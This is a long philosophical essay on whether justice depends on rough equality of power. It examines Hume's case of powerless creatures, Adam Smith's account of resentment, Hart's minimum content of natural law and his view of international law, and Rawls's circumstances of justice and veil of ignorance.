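Hume infers that rules of justice would be "totally useless" between masters and creatures because "no inconvenience ever results" from the masters' power. That is true only for the masters. Suppose a creature builds a hut worth 10 to it, and a human pulls the hut down for firewood worth 1. Under a rule against this, the human would lose 1 and the creature would keep 10. The rule is useless to the strong, but it does 9 more good than harm if everyone's interests count.

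Hume's earlier cases do not have this feature. Nobody would gain from rules of property in a land of plenty or a world of perfect generosity. Among the ruffians, one man's restraint would do no good unless the others joined him. The famine comes closest, since whoever owned the last bread would gain from a rule that let him keep it. But Hume suspends property in a famine so that the hungry can eat, whereas the creatures are the ones property would help.

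Hume cannot easily say that the losses of the weak don't count. Later in the same section, he writes that an unequal division of wealth robs the poor of more satisfaction than it adds to the rich. He rejects equal division anyway, because differences in skill and industry would soon upset it and only a tyranny could keep restoring it. These practical objections take for granted that the satisfaction of the poor matters.

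Hume might answer that "the public" means the members of a society, and that the creatures are not members. But his only reason for excluding them is that they are powerless. He would therefore be assuming that the interests of powerless beings are not part of the public interest, which is what he needed to show.

A more promising defence weakens Hume's conclusion. Baier points out that children have rights under laws that only adults make, so the creatures' powerlessness doesn't mean that the masters' rules could not protect them. On the reading she considers most charitable, Hume means only that nobody could depend on those rules to do so. Brian Barry similarly suggests in *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989) that Hume's account explains a great deal if one reads it as a theory of when moral constraints will actually be effective. His examples include what victorious armies have done to the people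 they defeated.

On that reading, Hume predicts how the strong will behave but does not say how they are permitted to behave. The reading fits his remark that justice "would never have place" between such unequal parties, but not his statement that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice", which is about what people owe. He seems not to have distinguished the prediction from the moral claim.

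Commentators also disagree about whether self-interest is the right test. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, reports that Barry and Martha Nussbaum take Hume to mean that there is no place for justice because the powerful have no interest in cooperating. Simon Hope disagrees, as does Arthur Kuflik in *Hume on Justice to Animals, Indians and Women* (Hume Studies, 1998). They argue that more than self-interest supports schemes of justice. Limongi agrees, saying that self-interest first led people to adopt the rules but that they go on to value them for the sake of society.

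Kuflik and Hope seem right about Hume's overall theory, which traces moral approval to sympathy with the public interest. But Barry and Nussbaum have the better reading of this paragraph, where Hume considers only inconvenience to the masters. If both readings are right, Hume's own theory gives him grounds to reject what he says about the creatures.

### Animals, Native Americans and women

After describing his imaginary species, Hume turns to three real groups. He says that human beings are "plainly" in the position of the masters towards animals, and leaves it to others to decide how far animals have reason. Their position is less plain than he thinks, because a bull can kill a farmer, and Hobbes's test counts those who can kill each other as equals. Zagorac points out that Hume himself describes animals as acting to preserve themselves and avoid pain. She adopts Kuflik's suggestion that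 Hume must mean *effective* resistance. A bull may kill one man, but cattle cannot make people treat them differently.

Hume describes the European conquest of America differently. The Europeans' great superiority, he writes, "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with regard to the Native Americans. The word "tempted" suggests that this was a convenient mistake. He adds that their superiority made the Europeans "throw off" the restraints of justice and even of humanity, which implies that those restraints had applied to them.

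Hume does not make clear what the Europeans' mistake was. They may have overestimated their power, or they may have been wrong to think that power settled the matter. On Hume's principle, only the first could have been an error about *justice*, since Native Americans had a claim to justice because they could resist. A conqueror they could not resist would, on the same principle, have been guilty of nothing worse than inhumanity. Hume also does not question that the Europeans were far superior or that the people they conquered were "barbarous". Earlier in the section, he says that a civilized nation at war with barbarians who observe no rules of war must stop observing them too.

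In many nations, Hume continues, men have reduced women to a similar slavery and made them incapable of owning property. Men are physically strong enough to maintain "this severe tyranny", but only "when united". Women can commonly break up the men's alliance by persuasion and charm, and so share in the rights of society. Hobbes had imagined the weak forming a confederacy against the strong, but Hume's women do not need one because they can divide the men.

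This leaves unclear whether women had a claim to justice in countries where they had not yet succeeded. If being able to make their resentment felt is enough, they had one all along. But if they had to make it felt first, then the more completely men subdued them, the less injustice there was. Hume's word "tyranny" suggests that he thought they already had the claim, though he never says so.

Baier believes that women were Hume's real subject throughout the passage. The *Treatise* has a chapter on the special duties of chastity and modesty that social conventions placed on women, and she thinks this would naturally have led Hume to ask whether women could have been parties to those conventions. This is a plausible explanation of why he added the new condition, and women fit his phrase "intermingled with men" much better than peoples across an ocean do. But Baier goes too far in calling it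 "very clear", since animals are the only group that Hume says plainly fits his description.

Limongi separates Hume's hypothesis about what would follow if there were such creatures from his examples, which concern whether any real group resembles them. On her reading, he seems to think that only animals do. She also argues that no such species could exist, because anyone who lives among creatures with feelings will come to share their resentment through sympathy. This second argument fails because by the "effects" of resentment Hume evidently means retaliation. He expects the masters to feel for the creatures, since he names compassion and kindness as the only check on the masters' will, but he still denies the creatures justice.

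Zagorac is more convincing when she says that Hume is interested in how the boundaries of justice widen. Two paragraphs after his examples, Hume describes rules that begin within a family, spread to a society of several families, and then spread further once separate societies start dealing with one another for mutual advantage. Outsiders might therefore become insiders. Drawing on Baier, Zagorac says that they could find a way to make their resentment felt. She adds that those already inside might see a wider public interest in protecting them.

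Shmidt (2014), in *The "Progress of the Sentiments" in Hume's Political Philosophy*, reads Hume as a theorist of social reform, partly because Hume makes justice depend on material and social circumstances of equality. If that is right, the premise can also guide policy, because people who value justice would have a reason to stop anyone from becoming strong enough to do without it.

### How much the laws of humanity protect

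Zagorac doubts that the laws of humanity would protect the powerless as well as justice would. If they did, it might not matter that the powerless lack justice. Hume's humanity, she writes, "feels extensive, but acts narrow". It is a disinterested concern for the happiness of others, and on her reading it extends to every being that can feel. But Hume also says that a small benefit to a friend stirs people more than a great benefit to a distant country, and that few people do much for others without expecting something in return.

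Zagorac also thinks that Hume leaves humane action largely optional, as something that only makes a person more admirable. That is a little unfair, since Hume says that people would be *bound* to treat the creatures gently. Zagorac herself notes that he counts a father's care for his children and the rich's help for the needy as duties.

The duty to the creatures is still very vague. Unlike a rule of property, which settles who keeps the hut, a duty of gentle treatment leaves the master to judge whether he can take it gently. Hume also says that the creatures must instantly give up whatever their masters covet. Zagorac observes that this kind of humanity begins only where the interests of the strong end. Hume himself gives some evidence for her view when he says that Europeans in America threw off humanity along with justice.

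Michael Ridge's *David Hume, Paternalist* (2010) raises a problem even for masters who are reliably kind. In his example, which Zagorac retells, travellers in an advanced spaceship meet rational beings whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The travellers can move them to another planet where they would live just as well. The beings refuse to leave, although what awaits them is entirely clear, and the travellers move them by force for their own good.

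A humane traveller would consider how much the beings hated being moved, and might leave them where they were if they hated it enough. But he would still be weighing their refusal against other considerations. If they had a right to decide for themselves, their refusal would settle the matter even if he were sure they were being foolish. Zagorac adds that the traveller might be the one who is wrong, and that humanity in Hume's sense contains no safeguard against mistaken beliefs.

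### Smith: resentment without a test of strength

Adam Smith (1723–1790), Hume's protégé, based justice on the resentment of injury, whether or not the victim can resist. *Smith's Humean Criticism of Hume's Account of the Origin of Justice* (Pack and Schliesser 2006) argues that Smith thought Hume had relied too heavily on reflection about what society needs. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith observes that almost everyone hates fraud and injustice, though few have considered whether society could survive without justice. They react to the injury itself. The victim resents it, and an onlooker who imagines himself in the victim's place resents it too.

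Smith compares this to the theft of a guinea. The victim pursues the thief because of that guinea, without first working out what theft might do to his whole fortune. In the same way, people demand punishment for a murder out of concern for "that very individual who has been injured", even if they found him odious.

Smith allows that usefulness sometimes matters more. *Parents, Politicians, and the Public* (Collison, 2016) discusses Smith's example of a sentinel who falls asleep on duty and must die because his carelessness could endanger the whole army. Onlookers approve of this execution only with an effort and would be glad to see him escape, which they would not feel about a murderer.

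On Smith's account, the strength of Hume's creatures is irrelevant, because an impartial onlooker would share their resentment at the destruction of their huts even though they cannot retaliate. The account also treats the broken arm in the land of plenty as an injustice. Smith thinks hunters who own almost nothing can still injure one another by violence or slander, so he allows for injustice where there is hardly any property.

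Pack and Schliesser suggest that Hume sensed that resentment was important but found no place for it in his theory, and that this may be why he wrote the paragraph about the creatures. The philosopher Stephen Darwall remarked to them that Hume seems to see why resentment matters, but that his system requires him to put everything in terms of mutual advantage.

Hume argues in the *Enquiry* that if justice came from an instinct, there would have to be an instinct for property as well, and nobody has ever heard of one. This is a reasonable argument about property, but Smith does not claim that justice is an instinct. As Pack and Schliesser explain, he thinks that resentment is natural and that people developed the institution of justice from it.

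Collison defends Hume on other grounds. Hume never supposed that ordinary people consult the public interest before they pay a debt. In the *Treatise* he says that this motive is too remote to affect most of them. They learn to feel strongly about property through sympathy and upbringing. This may well answer Smith's complaint about psychology, but it doesn't extend justice to the creatures, because their masters would have learned those feelings in a society that excluded the creatures.

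A different weakness of Smith's account is that real onlookers are not impartial. It requires only the fellow-feeling that people have with anyone "merely because he is our fellow-creature", yet he admits that most people care less about a stranger's misery than about a small convenience of their own. He also says that they are indifferent to the misery of their inferiors but feel the misfortunes of the great deeply. People may therefore resent injuries to the powerless much less than they should.

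Even when everyone shares a victim's resentment, the victim still needs someone to punish the offender. Smith thought society would crumble without such punishment, but he did not think governments had arisen to protect the weak. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that civil government, so far as it exists to secure property, really exists to defend the rich against the poor.

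## Hart: rough equality as a condition of workable law

H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992), an English legal philosopher, used the equality premise to explain why law has the content it has. As a legal positivist, he thought a rule could be valid law however unjust it was. But in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he rejects the stronger claim, held by some positivists, that law may have any content. He argues that a few obvious facts about human beings, including their rough equality, give any society that is going to last a reason to have certain rules.

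### Survival and five obvious facts

Older theories of natural law derived rules of conduct from an end that nature sets for human beings, which for Aristotle included cultivating the intellect and for Aquinas included knowing God. Hart starts from a more modest aim, survival, which he finds in Hobbes and Hume. He treats survival as something most people happen to want, not as something nature intends for them. Anyone who asks how people should live together takes this aim for granted, since he is not asking about the rules of "a suicide club".

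To this aim Hart adds five facts, which he calls truisms:

1. Human vulnerability. People sometimes attack one another, and their bodies are easy to injure. They need rules against violence before any others, because a law of inheritance is little use to people whom anyone may kill.
2. Approximate equality. Nobody is so much stronger than the rest that he can subdue them on his own for long.
3. Limited altruism. People are neither angels nor devils. Angels would never want to harm anyone and would not need rules, while devils who would destroy others at any cost to themselves could not keep any.
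4. Limited resources. Food, clothes and shelter are scarce and take work, so people need some form of property, though not necessarily private property. They also divide their labour, so they need ways to exchange goods and to bind themselves by promises.
5. Limited understanding and strength of will. Most people can see that the rules benefit them, but everyone feels the temptation to cheat, and many would give in to it if nobody punished cheats.

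Two of the five facts, limited altruism and limited resources, are also Hume's conditions for justice. The rules that follow from all five facts protect persons, property and promises, and Hart calls them the "minimum content of natural law".

Hart stresses that the truisms supply *reasons* for the rules, because a person could have them in mind when he decides that the rules are worth keeping. Psychologists might discover that no society can keep its laws unless parents feed and raise young children in a certain way, but that upbringing would be a cause of people's obedience, not their reason for obeying. Hart thinks some people must freely decide to keep the rules, because otherwise there would be nobody to force them on the rest.

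### Natural necessity

Hart says that such rules have a "natural necessity". He puts the claim that a state's legal system must punish at least some offences in a category of statements that hold only while human beings and their world keep their present features. The claim is more than an observation about what most states happen to do, but it is not true by definition, since people speak of international law although it has no organised punishments. Similarly, a house in a very cold country must have heating, although heating is no part of what the word "house" means.

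Hart had explained the idea three years earlier in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), where he supposes that people have become invulnerable to one another, "clad perhaps like giant land crabs with an impenetrable carapace", and can extract their food from the air. Rules against violence and theft would no longer have the special status they have for us. Such people might still adopt these rules, but they could manage without them.

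The crabs in Hart's 1958 example fully satisfy the equality premise, because none of them can overpower another. Yet they do not need a rule against killing, so equality alone is not a reason for forbearance. It matters in Hart's argument only because human beings can also hurt one another. The example changes two facts at once, vulnerability and the need for scarce food. In the 1961 chapter, Hart considers the facts one at a time, much as Hume had done, and so gives equality its own thought experiment.

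### What equality contributes

Hart's version of the premise is more cautious than Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest. Hart says only that no individual can dominate the others "without co-operation" for more than a short period, because "even the strongest must sleep at times" and loses his superiority while he does. Everyone, including the strongest, therefore does better under a system in which all restrain their aggression. Hart admits that such a system is irksome at times, but people who are roughly equal would find unrestrained aggression much worse.

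He then imagines people who are immensely stronger than others and "better able to dispense with rest". They might gain a lot by aggression and very little by forbearance. Hart notes that this gap could arise if a few people rose far above the present average or if most people fell far below it. His argument is a form of the reason claim. He does not say that the stronger people would do nothing wrong, and he never limits justice to equals.

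Later in the chapter, Hart relies on equality for a different purpose, in his account of punishment. He thinks people normally obey the law for reasons other than fear of punishment, but need punishment to assure them that cheats will not exploit them. Without that assurance, it would be foolish to obey. Punishment can provide it only if the people who support the law are stronger than the people who break it. Hart says they usually are, because the benefits of the rules are so obvious that willing supporters will normally outnumber any likely combination of offenders. This enforcement claim depends on equality because a larger group is reliably stronger only if no single person is as powerful as very many others.

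Law enforcement can fail well before anyone is strong enough to rule alone. Suppose that a village has a hundred ordinary people, each with a strength of 1, and that eighty of them support the law while twenty would rob the others. If strength adds up, the law's supporters outmatch the robbers four to one. Then a newcomer arrives with a strength of 70. He cannot subdue all hundred villagers if they unite, so he still has some reason to come to terms with them. But if he joins the twenty robbers, their side has a strength of 90 against 80, and the village can no longer punish any of them.

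Hart expects the weak in such a place to submit to the strong "on the best terms they could make" and to live under their "protection", a word he puts in quotation marks. He thinks scarce resources would lead to several strongholds, each with its own strong man. They would sometimes fight, though the risk of defeat might keep an uneasy peace, and they might accept rules about matters that none of them thought worth a war. That peace depends on there being more than one strong man. If there were only one, nobody could threaten him with defeat, and the weak could not switch their loyalty to a rival.

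### States instead of giants

Hart twice points to states as a real example of unequal power, which makes a fantasy of giants and pygmies unnecessary. States have differed vastly in strength and vulnerability. For centuries, he says, this has made organised punishment between them impossible and has kept international law from governing any matter they considered vital.

Hart wonders whether atomic weapons, "when available to all", will even out the balance and bring international law closer to ordinary criminal law, and he leaves the question open. Only nine states have such weapons today, so the world has never met his condition. There is reason to doubt that meeting it would make international law more like criminal law. If every state could devastate every other, each would have a strong motive for forbearance, as in Hobbes's argument. But punishing an offender would become more dangerous,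 because a single state could do terrible harm to any number of states that combined against it. Police can arrest a burglar because he is about as strong as one constable and they outnumber him. States with nuclear weapons might be equally able to hurt one another, yet each might still be too dangerous for the others to punish, even together.

Hart returns to states in his tenth chapter, where he asks whether international law is really law. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, sets out his reply to a sceptic who argues that if organised punishment is necessary within a state, it must also be necessary between states. Hart answers that the facts differ. Individuals have many opportunities to injure one another, so natural fear of the consequences would not be enough to restrain them. A war is public, may draw in other states, and has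 an uncertain outcome. To start one is, "even for the strongest power, to risk much" (quoted in Bisogni 2021, *The Question To Be Faced Is One of Fact*). Organised punishment would add little to this deterrent, since it might not frighten a very powerful state and might endanger the states that tried to carry it out.

On this reply, forbearance depends less on equality than the ninth chapter suggests. If attacking is risky even for the strongest state, then very unequal parties can have a reason to leave one another alone. The scope claim would then not follow from the reason claim. But this deterrent works best where outsiders are likely to step in, and the Athenians who attacked Melos had decided that outsiders would not.

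The comparison supports the enforcement claim more strongly. Hart did not think the United Nations had changed the situation, because a veto could paralyse its Security Council whenever force was needed. The five states with a veto included the strongest in the world, so the veto protected the offenders whom others would find hardest to punish. More than sixty years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, international law still has no enforcement comparable to that of a developed state. It has traditionally relied on "self-help", in which states act on their own to defend their rights.

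Most later writers dislike Hart's tenth chapter for a different reason, which is its claim that international law is a set of rules rather than a legal system. Hart thought a legal system needed both primary rules, which tell people what to do, and secondary rules, which settle how to identify, change and apply the primary ones, and that international law had hardly any secondary rules. Jeremy Waldron (2013), in *International Law*, calls this part of the chapter obtuse, but he counts what Hart says about the absence of organised sanctions among the chapter's insights.

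Payandeh's criticism has more bearing on equality. He objects that Hart compares international law only with private and criminal law, and suggests that international law would look less peculiar beside constitutional law. Payandeh is interested in legal structure, but his comparison also raises a problem about power. Constitutional law is supposed to restrain a government that commands the police and the army, so if judges' rulings against that government work, it can't be because the judges are stronger.

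Hart's view suggests an answer, since he insists that all coercive power rests on people who cooperate willingly. A leader can do little without the many people who make up the government. If enough soldiers and officials accept the constitution, they can outmatch a president who defies it. The enforcement claim can then survive, provided that everyone who would refuse an unlawful order counts as a law-keeper. The balance of strength therefore depends on what people are willing to do as well as on weapons and numbers.

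Lefkowitz (2017), in *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, defends Hart against both Waldron and Payandeh. He reads Hart as mainly concerned that international society has no division of labour in law, with some people specialising in making rules and others in applying or enforcing them. He replies to Payandeh that constitutional disputes in a well-run state leave most of its law settled, whereas a much wider range of international rules suffers from uncertainty and inefficient enforcement. This reading of the chapter is more charitable, and it fits what Hart says about power, because a specialised enforcer could do little against states that nobody can overpower.

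Hart still counts international law as law, because states treat its rules as binding and argue over them by citing treaties, precedents and legal writings. So rough equality is a condition of law backed by organised force, rather than of law in general. Most people need law of that kind to be safe from their neighbours.

### Whom the rules protect

Lefkowitz adds in a note that one might credit a well-functioning international order with restraining violence, theft and fraud between states, "though not between states and colonies". Hart sees the same limit within a single society. To last, a society must extend the protection of its rules to some of its members, but it need not, "unfortunately", extend it to all.

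His examples are slavery, Nazi Germany and South Africa, then under apartheid. In such places, he says, members of the dominant group may be very sensitive to one another's claims while regarding everyone else as things to use. He recalls a scene from *Huckleberry Finn* in which Aunt Sally asks whether a steamboat explosion hurt anyone. Huck says no, it only killed a black man, and she replies that this was lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. The law might treat even the killing of a slave only as an offence against his owner.

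In the 1958 lecture, Hart had already allowed that a legal system could deny "a vast rightless slave population" any protection from violence and theft. Such a system would fail his minimum test only if it protected nobody, not even the slave-owners. He added that people excluded in this way have no reason to obey the law except fear, and have every moral reason to revolt.

These societies do not contradict his claim about approximate equality. A slave-owner has to sleep like anyone else, and any of his slaves could kill him in his sleep. He stays in power because other owners would come to his aid and the slaves cannot easily combine. If twenty owners always act together and eighty slaves never can, each slave who resists faces odds of twenty to one, even though the slaves outnumber the owners four to one and all hundred people are equally strong. Hart says the oppressed group may be large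 or small, depending on how well the rulers are armed, disciplined and loyal to one another, and on whether their victims can organise. In South Africa, a white minority of about a fifth of the population ruled everyone else.

Equality between individuals therefore does not prevent one group from dominating another. Hart's premise allows for this because it includes the words "without co-operation". A strong man who posts a guard at his door can sleep safely as long as he keeps on good terms with the guard. This gives him a reason for forbearance towards the guard, and so perhaps towards the guard's family, but not towards the people the two of them rob. Hobbes and the *Anonymus Iamblichi* had counted on the weak to combine, but masters also gain power by combining, as Hume saw in men's tyranny over women.

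The enforcement claim doesn't help the victims either, because where the rules permit slavery, a slave who runs away is the offender. Hart also suggests that organised law can make oppression worse. A small society governed by custom, without courts or police, has trouble settling disputes and changing its rules. A state with a legislature, courts and officials can do both, but it can also use its power to oppress "numbers with whose support it can dispense". How many people that includes depends on whose work the rulers need, which is one reason the prospect of machines that could replace soldiers and officials has made the question urgent again.

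### Is survival too little to build on?

Some critics think that Hart's argument yields so little protection because it assumes so little. Sherwin (1986), in *Opening Hart's Concept of Law*, says that the minimum content of natural law does not supply even a minimum of *moral* content and cannot show that a legal system has legitimate authority. It also fails, according to Sherwin, to rule out two views Hart rejected: that legal obligation is only coercion and that law may have any content.

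Sherwin is right about legitimacy, since the law of the slave-owning society passes Hart's test even though only threats bind the slaves to it. But Hart agrees that people may accept a legal system out of self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do, without believing that they morally ought to. Sherwin goes too far about the content of law. Nobody would have a reason to willingly support a system that protected nobody's life or property, and this is enough to show, as Hart claims, that law cannot have just any content.

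Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, objected to Hart's choice of survival as the central aim. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to Hart's lecture, he had accused Hart of ignoring a "morality of order" that people must respect to make law at all. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he took up the minimum content, borrowing Aquinas's remark that a captain whose highest aim was to preserve his ship would keep it in port for ever. Fuller thought that people want more from society than survival, and that if one aim was central, it was to keep open the channels through which they tell one another what they perceive, feel and want.

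The remark about the captain is true, but Hart never called survival the highest aim. He chose it because nearly everyone shares it, including people who disagree about other aims, and because people need to survive to pursue whatever else they want. In the 1958 lecture he says that beyond this minimum, people's purposes in living together vary and conflict too much to show that law must contain anything more.

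A richer aim than survival might not have protected the slaves either. Masters who valued knowledge or open communication could pursue these among themselves and exclude everyone else. Aristotle defended slavery even though his account of the human good was far more ambitious than Hart's. Condemning the masters requires a further premise about whom the rules are for, and that premise does not follow from the aim of survival or from equality of strength.

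## Rawls: equal power as setting, equal moral standing as ground

John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher, also started from people who cannot dominate one another. But he came to give a separate answer to the question of whom the rules are for, which Hart's argument leaves open. In his mature view, anyone who can understand principles of justice and act on them is owed equal justice, however weak they are. Critics have asked whether he could hold this view and still count rough equality of power among the circumstances of justice.

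### A pact with a commitment in advance

In his 1958 essay on justice as fairness, Rawls imagines people who already share a set of institutions and who meet from time to time to discuss complaints about them. They are rational, mostly look after themselves or their families, and are "sufficiently equal in power and ability" that normally none can dominate the others. He admits this condition is vague but sees no need to make it more exact.

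Before the people Rawls imagines hear any complaints, each proposes principles for judging his own, knowing that the same principles will apply to everyone else's and that he cannot drop them when they stop suiting him. A landlord might like a rule that favours landlords, but in twenty years he may be a tenant. Each person will therefore propose the kind of principle he would want if his enemy were going to assign him his place in society. Rawls thinks such people could settle on two principles. Everyone has an equal right to the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for all, and inequalities are acceptable only if they work to everyone's advantage and attach to positions open to all.

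Rawls says his account resembles the older view of justice as a pact resting on a balance of power. He traces that view to the Greek Sophists, professional teachers of the fifth century BCE, and finds all or part of it in Glaucon's speech, the debate at Melos, Epicurus, Hobbes and Hume. He counts game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, as its most recent variant. But he says his account differs in several ways. He assumes only that people press conflicting claims whenever a question of justice comes up, not that they are selfish by nature. Saints working together for a single religious end would rarely face such a question. His parties also agree on standards for judging their institutions, including ones that have existed for centuries, rather than bargaining over who gets what.

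Glaucon's pact also differs from Rawls's agreement in that it lasts only as long as the balance of power does. Rawls thinks that people who knowingly accept the benefits of a fair arrangement owe it to one another to do their part when their turn comes, even if they could gain by cheating. He calls this the duty of fair play, and says that a tax-dodger who enjoys the benefits of government violates it. Having a morality, in his view, is like having made a firm commitment in advance. Equal power is part of his description of people's circumstances, and the commitment represents the limits that morality places on people in those circumstances.

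The separation is not yet complete in the 1958 essay, because the parties know who they are. A man who could count on staying far stronger than his neighbours would have little to fear from a change of fortune and could refuse any principle that required him to give up much. Rawls argues that the parties would begin from equality because nobody has a way to win special advantages for himself, but this argument depends partly on the assumption that nobody can dominate the others. Rawls also counts nations and business firms as "persons", and the assumption is less plausible for some of these, such as Athens and Melos, which were too unequal in power to meet his condition.

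### The condition in *A Theory of Justice*

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) puts equal power among the circumstances of justice, which he defines as the normal conditions under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary. He imagines many people living in the same territory at the same time. They are "roughly similar in physical and mental powers", or at any rate "their capacities are comparable in that no one among them can dominate the rest". All are vulnerable to attack, and the "united force" of others can block anyone's plans. Resources are moderately scarce. He calls these the objective circumstances. The subjective ones are that people have different plans of life, make conflicting claims on behalf of those plans, and have limited knowledge and judgment.

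Rawls says that his summary adds nothing essential to Hume's fuller discussion. But his footnote also cites Hart's pages on the five truisms, and his words about dominating the rest are closer to Hart than to Hume. Hume's creatures fall outside justice because they cannot resist, whereas Rawls's wording is mainly about a person who could overpower everyone else.

Suppose a village has a thousand ordinary people and one woman who cannot leave her bed. She is not "roughly similar" to the others in physical power, so the village fails the first half of Rawls's condition. It passes the second half because nobody can dominate the rest, and the phrase "or at any rate" suggests that the second half is what he needs. South Africa under apartheid also passes, as it fitted Hart's version of the premise, so on this reading the condition allows a good deal of domination.

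Rawls also gives a shorter description, which he says he often uses for simplicity. The circumstances of justice hold whenever people "put forward conflicting claims to the division of social advantages" under moderate scarcity. This version does not mention power, and much of the later argument depends on whether it abbreviates the longer version or replaces it.

Equal power became less prominent in Rawls's later work. When he restated his theory towards the end of his life, he listed moderate scarcity and the need for cooperation as objective circumstances, but did not mention the inability to dominate. In a late essay included in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) says that people who propose terms of cooperation must believe that their fellow citizens could reasonably accept those terms as free equals, and not because they were "dominated or manipulated". In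 1958, by contrast, he had assumed that nobody could dominate the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* adds that *Political Liberalism* emphasises the subjective circumstances, above all that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality.

### How the veil removes bargaining power

The main change from the essay to *A Theory of Justice* is the veil of ignorance. Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society's basic institutions if they did not know their own place in it. He calls this imaginary choice the original position. The parties do not know their class, wealth, intelligence or strength, or even what they want out of life. They know general facts about economics and psychology, and that the circumstances of justice hold.

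Under these conditions, Rawls says, the parties have no basis for bargaining in the usual sense. Someone might threaten to hold out for principles that favoured him, but he would not know which principles those were. The strong could not form a coalition against the weak either, since nobody would know whether to join it. Because the parties are equally rational and have the same information, the same arguments convince all of them, so one person reasoning behind the veil can represent everyone.

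The effect is clearest in comparison with John Locke's social contract, in which people know who they are when they leave the state of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thought this knowledge was why Locke could accept a state in which only men with enough property could vote. The parties start with equal political rights, but those without property need an agreement more and will give up their rights to get one. Behind the veil, a rich man cannot hold out for a property qualification because he does not know that he is rich.

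The veil of ignorance therefore keeps stronger parties from dictating the terms, which equal power had helped to do in Rawls's 1958 paper "Justice as Fairness." A giant who did not know he was a giant would have no more influence over the terms than anyone else.

The veil leaves one imbalance of power in place. The parties do not know which generation they belong to, but they know that they all belong to the same one, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations, who can do nothing to them in return. Rawls rejects this result. He supposes that the parties care about their descendants, and requires them to choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. If he had held the scope claim, he could have left the result alone, since people who do not exist yet cannot resist us. But the need for this repair shows that a fair agreement among contemporaries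 does not automatically protect people outside it.

### The trumpeter and the pianist

Even people of equal strength can have unequal bargaining power, because failure to agree may hurt one side less than the other. That side then has a threat advantage. Rawls discusses an example from R. B. Braithwaite's 1955 study of how game theory might help moral philosophers. Two musicians, Matthew and Luke, have to divide their playing time. Matthew, who plays the trumpet, would rather they both played at once than that neither did, while Luke, who plays the piano, would rather neither played. On Braithwaite's analysis, the fair division gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17.

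A simpler example than Braithwaite's shows where the extra evenings come from. Suppose there are ten evenings to divide, that playing alone for an evening is worth 1 point to either man, and that listening to the other is worth nothing. If they fail to agree, both will play every night. Matthew minds the noise less, so he would get 3 points from the ten evenings and Luke would get 1. An agreement is worth 10 points in all, which is 6 more than the 4 they would have without one. If they split the 6 equally, Matthew gets 3 + 3 = 6 evenings and Luke gets 1 + 3 = 4. Matthew is no stronger than Luke and enjoys playing alone no more than Luke does, so he gets more evenings only because he would do better than Luke without an agreement.

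Rawls then changes the instruments. Matthew now plays jazz drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing, while Luke plays sonatas on the violin. In the simplified version, Matthew would get all 10 points without an agreement and Luke would get none, so there would be no gain to split. The "fair" division would let Matthew drum every night, and Rawls says that on Braithwaite's analysis, too, Matthew could play as often as he liked. Rawls concludes, "Clearly something has gone wrong."

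Rawls's diagnosis changed a little over the years. In 1958, he said that Braithwaite had left out the concept of morality, but allowed that game theory might describe rational egoists' behavior very well. In *A Theory of Justice*, he says that the analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point. If a theory takes everyone's preferences and circumstances as given, a person can gain from being hard to annoy. Rawls designed the original position to supply a better starting point.

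Rawls also denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all. He requires any conception of justice to order conflicting claims. Trial by combat does this in a sense, because somebody wins, but he says people accept principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning. The ordering must therefore rest on relevant facts about people that do not depend on their social position or their ability to intimidate, which excludes threat advantage by definition.

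A defender of mutual advantage theory could reply that the bargain avoids force, since Matthew and Luke may reach it without either disturbing the other. This is true, but the division still reflects what each man could have inflicted on the other. Rawls wants to exclude that influence as well, and his reason is a moral one. He says that he does not derive his requirements from the meaning of moral words, and that their merit depends on the theory they lead to. He also says that he wants to define the original position "so that we get the desired solution". His argument will not persuade somebody who sees nothing wrong with Matthew's extra evenings, though that view is hard to hold in the case where Matthew takes up the drums.

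### Equal justice above a threshold

In section 77 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that human beings are entitled to equal justice because of their moral personality, and strength plays no part here either. Moral personality consists of two capacities. The first is the capacity to have a conception of one's own good, in the form of a rational plan of life. The second is the capacity to have a sense of justice, a normally effective desire to apply and act on principles of justice, at least to some minimum degree.

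Rawls holds that people have equal claims even though they have these capacities to different degrees. He compares moral personality to being inside a circle. The points inside a circle lie at different distances from its centre, but all are equally inside it. Rawls calls being inside a "range property", and he thinks moral personality is one too. Suppose we could score people's sense of justice from 0 to 100 and the minimum were 20. Someone who scored 25 would have the same basic rights as someone who scored 95. The second person might make a better judge and could receive whatever benefits properly go with that office, but not a larger share of liberty.

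Rawls suspects that people find this puzzling because they assume that justice means maximising something. If it meant maximising total satisfaction, for instance, it might require giving more rights to people who are better at producing or enjoying satisfaction. His theory has no total to maximise, so it gives no reason to look for differences above the minimum.

Rawls also counts the capacity where it has not yet developed, so infants have basic rights, which their parents or guardians normally exercise for them. An orphan has a claim of her own on his account, whereas on Hobbes's theory a thief who robbed her did not wrong her.

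Hume's powerless creatures, who were rational and resented ill treatment, would probably have a sense of justice too. Rawls distinguishes resentment from anger. A person who resents an injury accepts some principle of right that the injury violates, whereas two egoists who cheat each other can be furious but have no ground for complaint. If Hume's creatures feel resentment in this strict sense, they have a sense of justice, even though they cannot make anyone feel the effects of their resentment.

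Rawls sums up his view as "Those who can give justice are owed justice." This is still a form of reciprocity, like Glaucon's pact, but people exchange fairness rather than safety from one another. A paralysed woman who is no danger to her neighbours may still be able to keep her word and judge their disputes impartially, and on Rawls's view she would then be owed justice.

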